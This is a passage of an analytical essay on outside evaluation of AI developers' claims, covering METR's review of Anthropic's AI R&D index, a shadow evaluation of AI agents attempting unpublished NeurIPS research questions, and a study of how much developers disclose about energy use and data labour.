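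METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had cut material, and its report includes a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But readers still have to take the central judgement on trust. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it.

Anthropic's reason is fair, since details of how a company speeds up its research are probably among its most valuable secrets. As a result, the best-informed outside assessment of AI research at any company is also one of the hardest to check. Anthropic also said publicly that other developers could reproduce its index with third-party validation, according to Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Validators would face the same secrecy, because the index comes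 from confidential work records.

### Two papers marked by the people who wrote them first

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found a way to test research ability from outside AI companies. One existing method gives agents a number to improve, such as a model's training speed, which a script can check, but it doesn't test whether they can choose what to study. Another is to submit AI-written papers to a conference, but acceptance is close to random for many papers. Two NeurIPS committees that reviewed the same submissions disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit 20 papers and announce only the one that was accepted.

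Kirgis and colleagues instead ran what they call a shadow evaluation. They found two research teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS but not yet made them public. Each team wrote down its main research question without hinting at promising approaches. An AI agent then tried to answer it, and the researchers graded the result as if reviewing it for the conference. The answers weren't on the web, so the agent couldn't look them up or remember them, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

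One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles the data it was built for. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8, ran in an open-source harness called OpenClaw. For each paper it had six days, $3,000 of credit for its own reasoning, further credit for experiments, and full access to the web.

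The persona paper got 2, a rejection, on the conference's scale from 1 to 6, and the other paper got 1, a strong rejection. David Africa, who marked the persona paper, called the experiments and choices of method "bizarre, and hard to understand". The other marker, Viet Nguyen, objected that the agent had tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no such signal existed.

The agents did far better at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and they solved every technical problem without help except for one bug in the harness. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The same group had given the agents a median 30% chance of producing a paper worth at least a weak acceptance.

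The agents lacked judgement about when to give up on an idea and when to persist. On the persona question, the agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and their own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats to the existing argument instead of starting again. Each finished with more than half of its $3,000 budget unspent.

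The team reran the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex to see whether a different harness would help. Opus had spent too little of its budget, but this agent spent all $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It found a real dataset, whereas Opus had relied almost entirely on artificial ones. Otherwise it made most of the same mistakes, including running underpowered experiments and contributing nothing new.

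Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is thin in several ways. They did five runs, two of them pilots, on two questions. The markers knew that an AI had written the papers, may have preferred their own approach, and also co-authored the study. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. To let others check for bias, the team published the reviews and much of the raw record, though not the logs for the paper that is still private. The team also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited what it can do in advanced AI research.

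All of this is compatible with the 26% figure. An agent that debugs machines and runs experiments from a high-level prompt could well count as leading those tasks, while a person still picks the question and notices when the answer is worthless. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended research rather than steady improvement against a fixed measure. If it is mostly the latter, their result matters less for how fast AI will improve. Together, the two measurements suggest that a company can hand over a large share of its research work before its models can do research in the ordinary sense.

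### Energy and labour

Developers also make claims about electricity use and working conditions, which aren't capabilities, and some of the people who evaluate capabilities check these claims too. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), from the EvalEval coalition, is the most complete count. It examines the reports that developers published with 186 model releases, along with 248 later sources, 211 of them purely third-party. It covers seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the labour of people who label data and moderate content.

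Annotators scored each report from 0 to 3 for how much detail it gave on each topic. A report got 0 if it didn't mention the topic, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 for a result that a reader could properly understand or repeat. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' reports averaged 2.64.

The gap is real but smaller than it looks. Developers' release reports omitted about two-thirds of the topics, and the study scored each omission as zero, whereas its tables suggest that outsiders received marks only for the topics they chose to cover. By a rough calculation from those tables, leaving out the omissions would raise the developers' average to about 1.9. The researchers also included only peer-reviewed papers in their search for outside studies, and these have to explain their methods in a way that launch announcements don't. In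 addition, the marks measure detail rather than quality, so a careful description of a poor test could earn a 3.

Outsiders can largely make up for what developers leave out about bias and sensitive content, because anyone with access to a model can ask it questions and study the answers. They can't do the same for labour, which only 15 of the 186 developer reports mentioned and for which the study found no third-party evaluation.

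Energy use falls between medicine and automated AI research in how easily outsiders can evaluate it. Anyone can run a downloadable model on their own machine and measure the electricity it uses, so it isn't surprising that the study found 18 outside environmental evaluations of models from Alibaba, whose models in the sample were all open, and none for Anthropic, whose models were all closed. Even with an open model, these measurements cover only the energy used to run it on the tester's hardware, not the energy used to train it.

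To estimate the carbon emissions from training a model, an outsider would need a few numbers that only the developer has. Suppose a developer uses 10,000 chips for 90 days, each drawing an average of 700 watts, and cooling and other overheads add a fifth. Training then uses about 18 million kilowatt-hours. That would emit about 900 tonnes of carbon dioxide on a grid that emits 50 grams per kilowatt-hour, and about 12,700 tonnes on one that emits 700 grams. The data center's location alone changes the estimate 14-fold, and developers don't always know where it is. One interviewee said that some computing providers "will not tell you the zip code of their data center".

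Developers used to disclose more about environmental cost. Reports for the four models in the sample released in the third quarter of 2022 scored an average of 2.25 on this topic, while reports for the 11 released in the third quarter of 2025 averaged 0.18. Single quarters contain few models, but the decline also shows up within individual companies. Ignorance of the figures can't be the whole explanation, since companies once published them.

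### Why developers say so little

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people who work on AI models or evaluations, and their explanations fall into two groups, one of which is about motive. An employee of a for-profit company called the environment "a touchy subject" and said that companies publish nothing because they don't want to look bad. Another said that their company played down bias in the current political climate, and that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

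The other explanations concern resources. An interviewee who builds evaluations said that most of these topics have no meaningful tests and that designing them takes an enormous amount of time. A non-profit employee cited a shortage of research staff. Sensitive content got the most attention, partly because it is easier to define and partly because a chatbot that produces hate speech embarrasses its maker.

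The interviews give fairly weak support to the idea that silence is often a choice. Only five of the ten interviewees worked for for-profit companies, and the researchers found them through their own contacts. The interviewers also showed people charts of the declining reports before asking why the decline had happened, which encourages interviewees to offer an explanation whether or not they know the real one. All ten were based in North America or Europe, seven in the United States. Some of the study's authors had worked on models or evaluations that it analysed, though they say they applied the same rules to every model and evaluation.

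### Money or disclosure

The table applies the six conditions for a strong assessment to the outside evidence in each field.

| Condition | Medicine | AI doing AI research | Energy and labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders write and run it | Yes, apart from HealthBench and the Nairobi study | Yes for the two papers, no for the companies' own measures | Some energy studies, none on labour |
| Questions held out | Partly | Yes, the papers were unpublished | No questions to leak |
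| Covers reluctant developers | Yes, once a model is on sale | Mostly, but Anthropic limited its strongest model | Only for models anyone can download |
| Bad results published | Yes | Yes, with marks and most logs | Yes, where outsiders can measure |
| Repeated and renewed | Benchmarks yes, trials seldom | Larger follow-up planned | Developers now report less |
| Human baseline or link to work | Control group in the Oxford trial | Researchers' own papers on the same questions | Would need meter readings and pay records |

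Independent evaluation in medicine mostly lacks money. Nobody refused the Oxford researchers anything, and if a funder paid for the same trial every year with that year's models, the public would get information that no benchmark provides. Regulators could require these trials, but a funder could pay for them without a requirement.

More money would also allow many more shadow evaluations. Kirgis and colleagues allowed up to $3,000 of model credit for each, so fifty would use at most $150,000, plus the cost of experiments. Expert time is the tighter limit, because marking 50 papers at three days each would take 150 working days from people who had just spent months on the same questions.

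The 26% is different, because outsiders can't reconstruct what happened on Anthropic's Slack, whatever their budget. But an evaluator already working inside the company could check the figure without Anthropic publishing its records. The evaluator could rate 200 randomly chosen tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, then publish only its own percentage. The standard error would be about three percentage points, small enough to tell 26% from 15%. Anthropic has said that embedded evaluators will monitor measurements like this one, so the arrangement is partly in place.

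Disclosure matters most for energy and labour. Outside researchers can't measure the electricity that a finished training run used, however much funding they have, because the record is in someone's bills. Developers can reasonably object that publishing chip-hours would show rivals how much computing they had, but a total for energy and emissions, audited against the bills, would reveal much less. Funding would help a little with labour, since researchers can find and interview data workers. But those workers often can't know which model their labels went into, and only the developer can say how many people it used, in which countries and on what pay. If the interviewee who spoke of product adoption, business metrics and regulation was right, developers will publish those numbers when a law requires it or a large customer asks.
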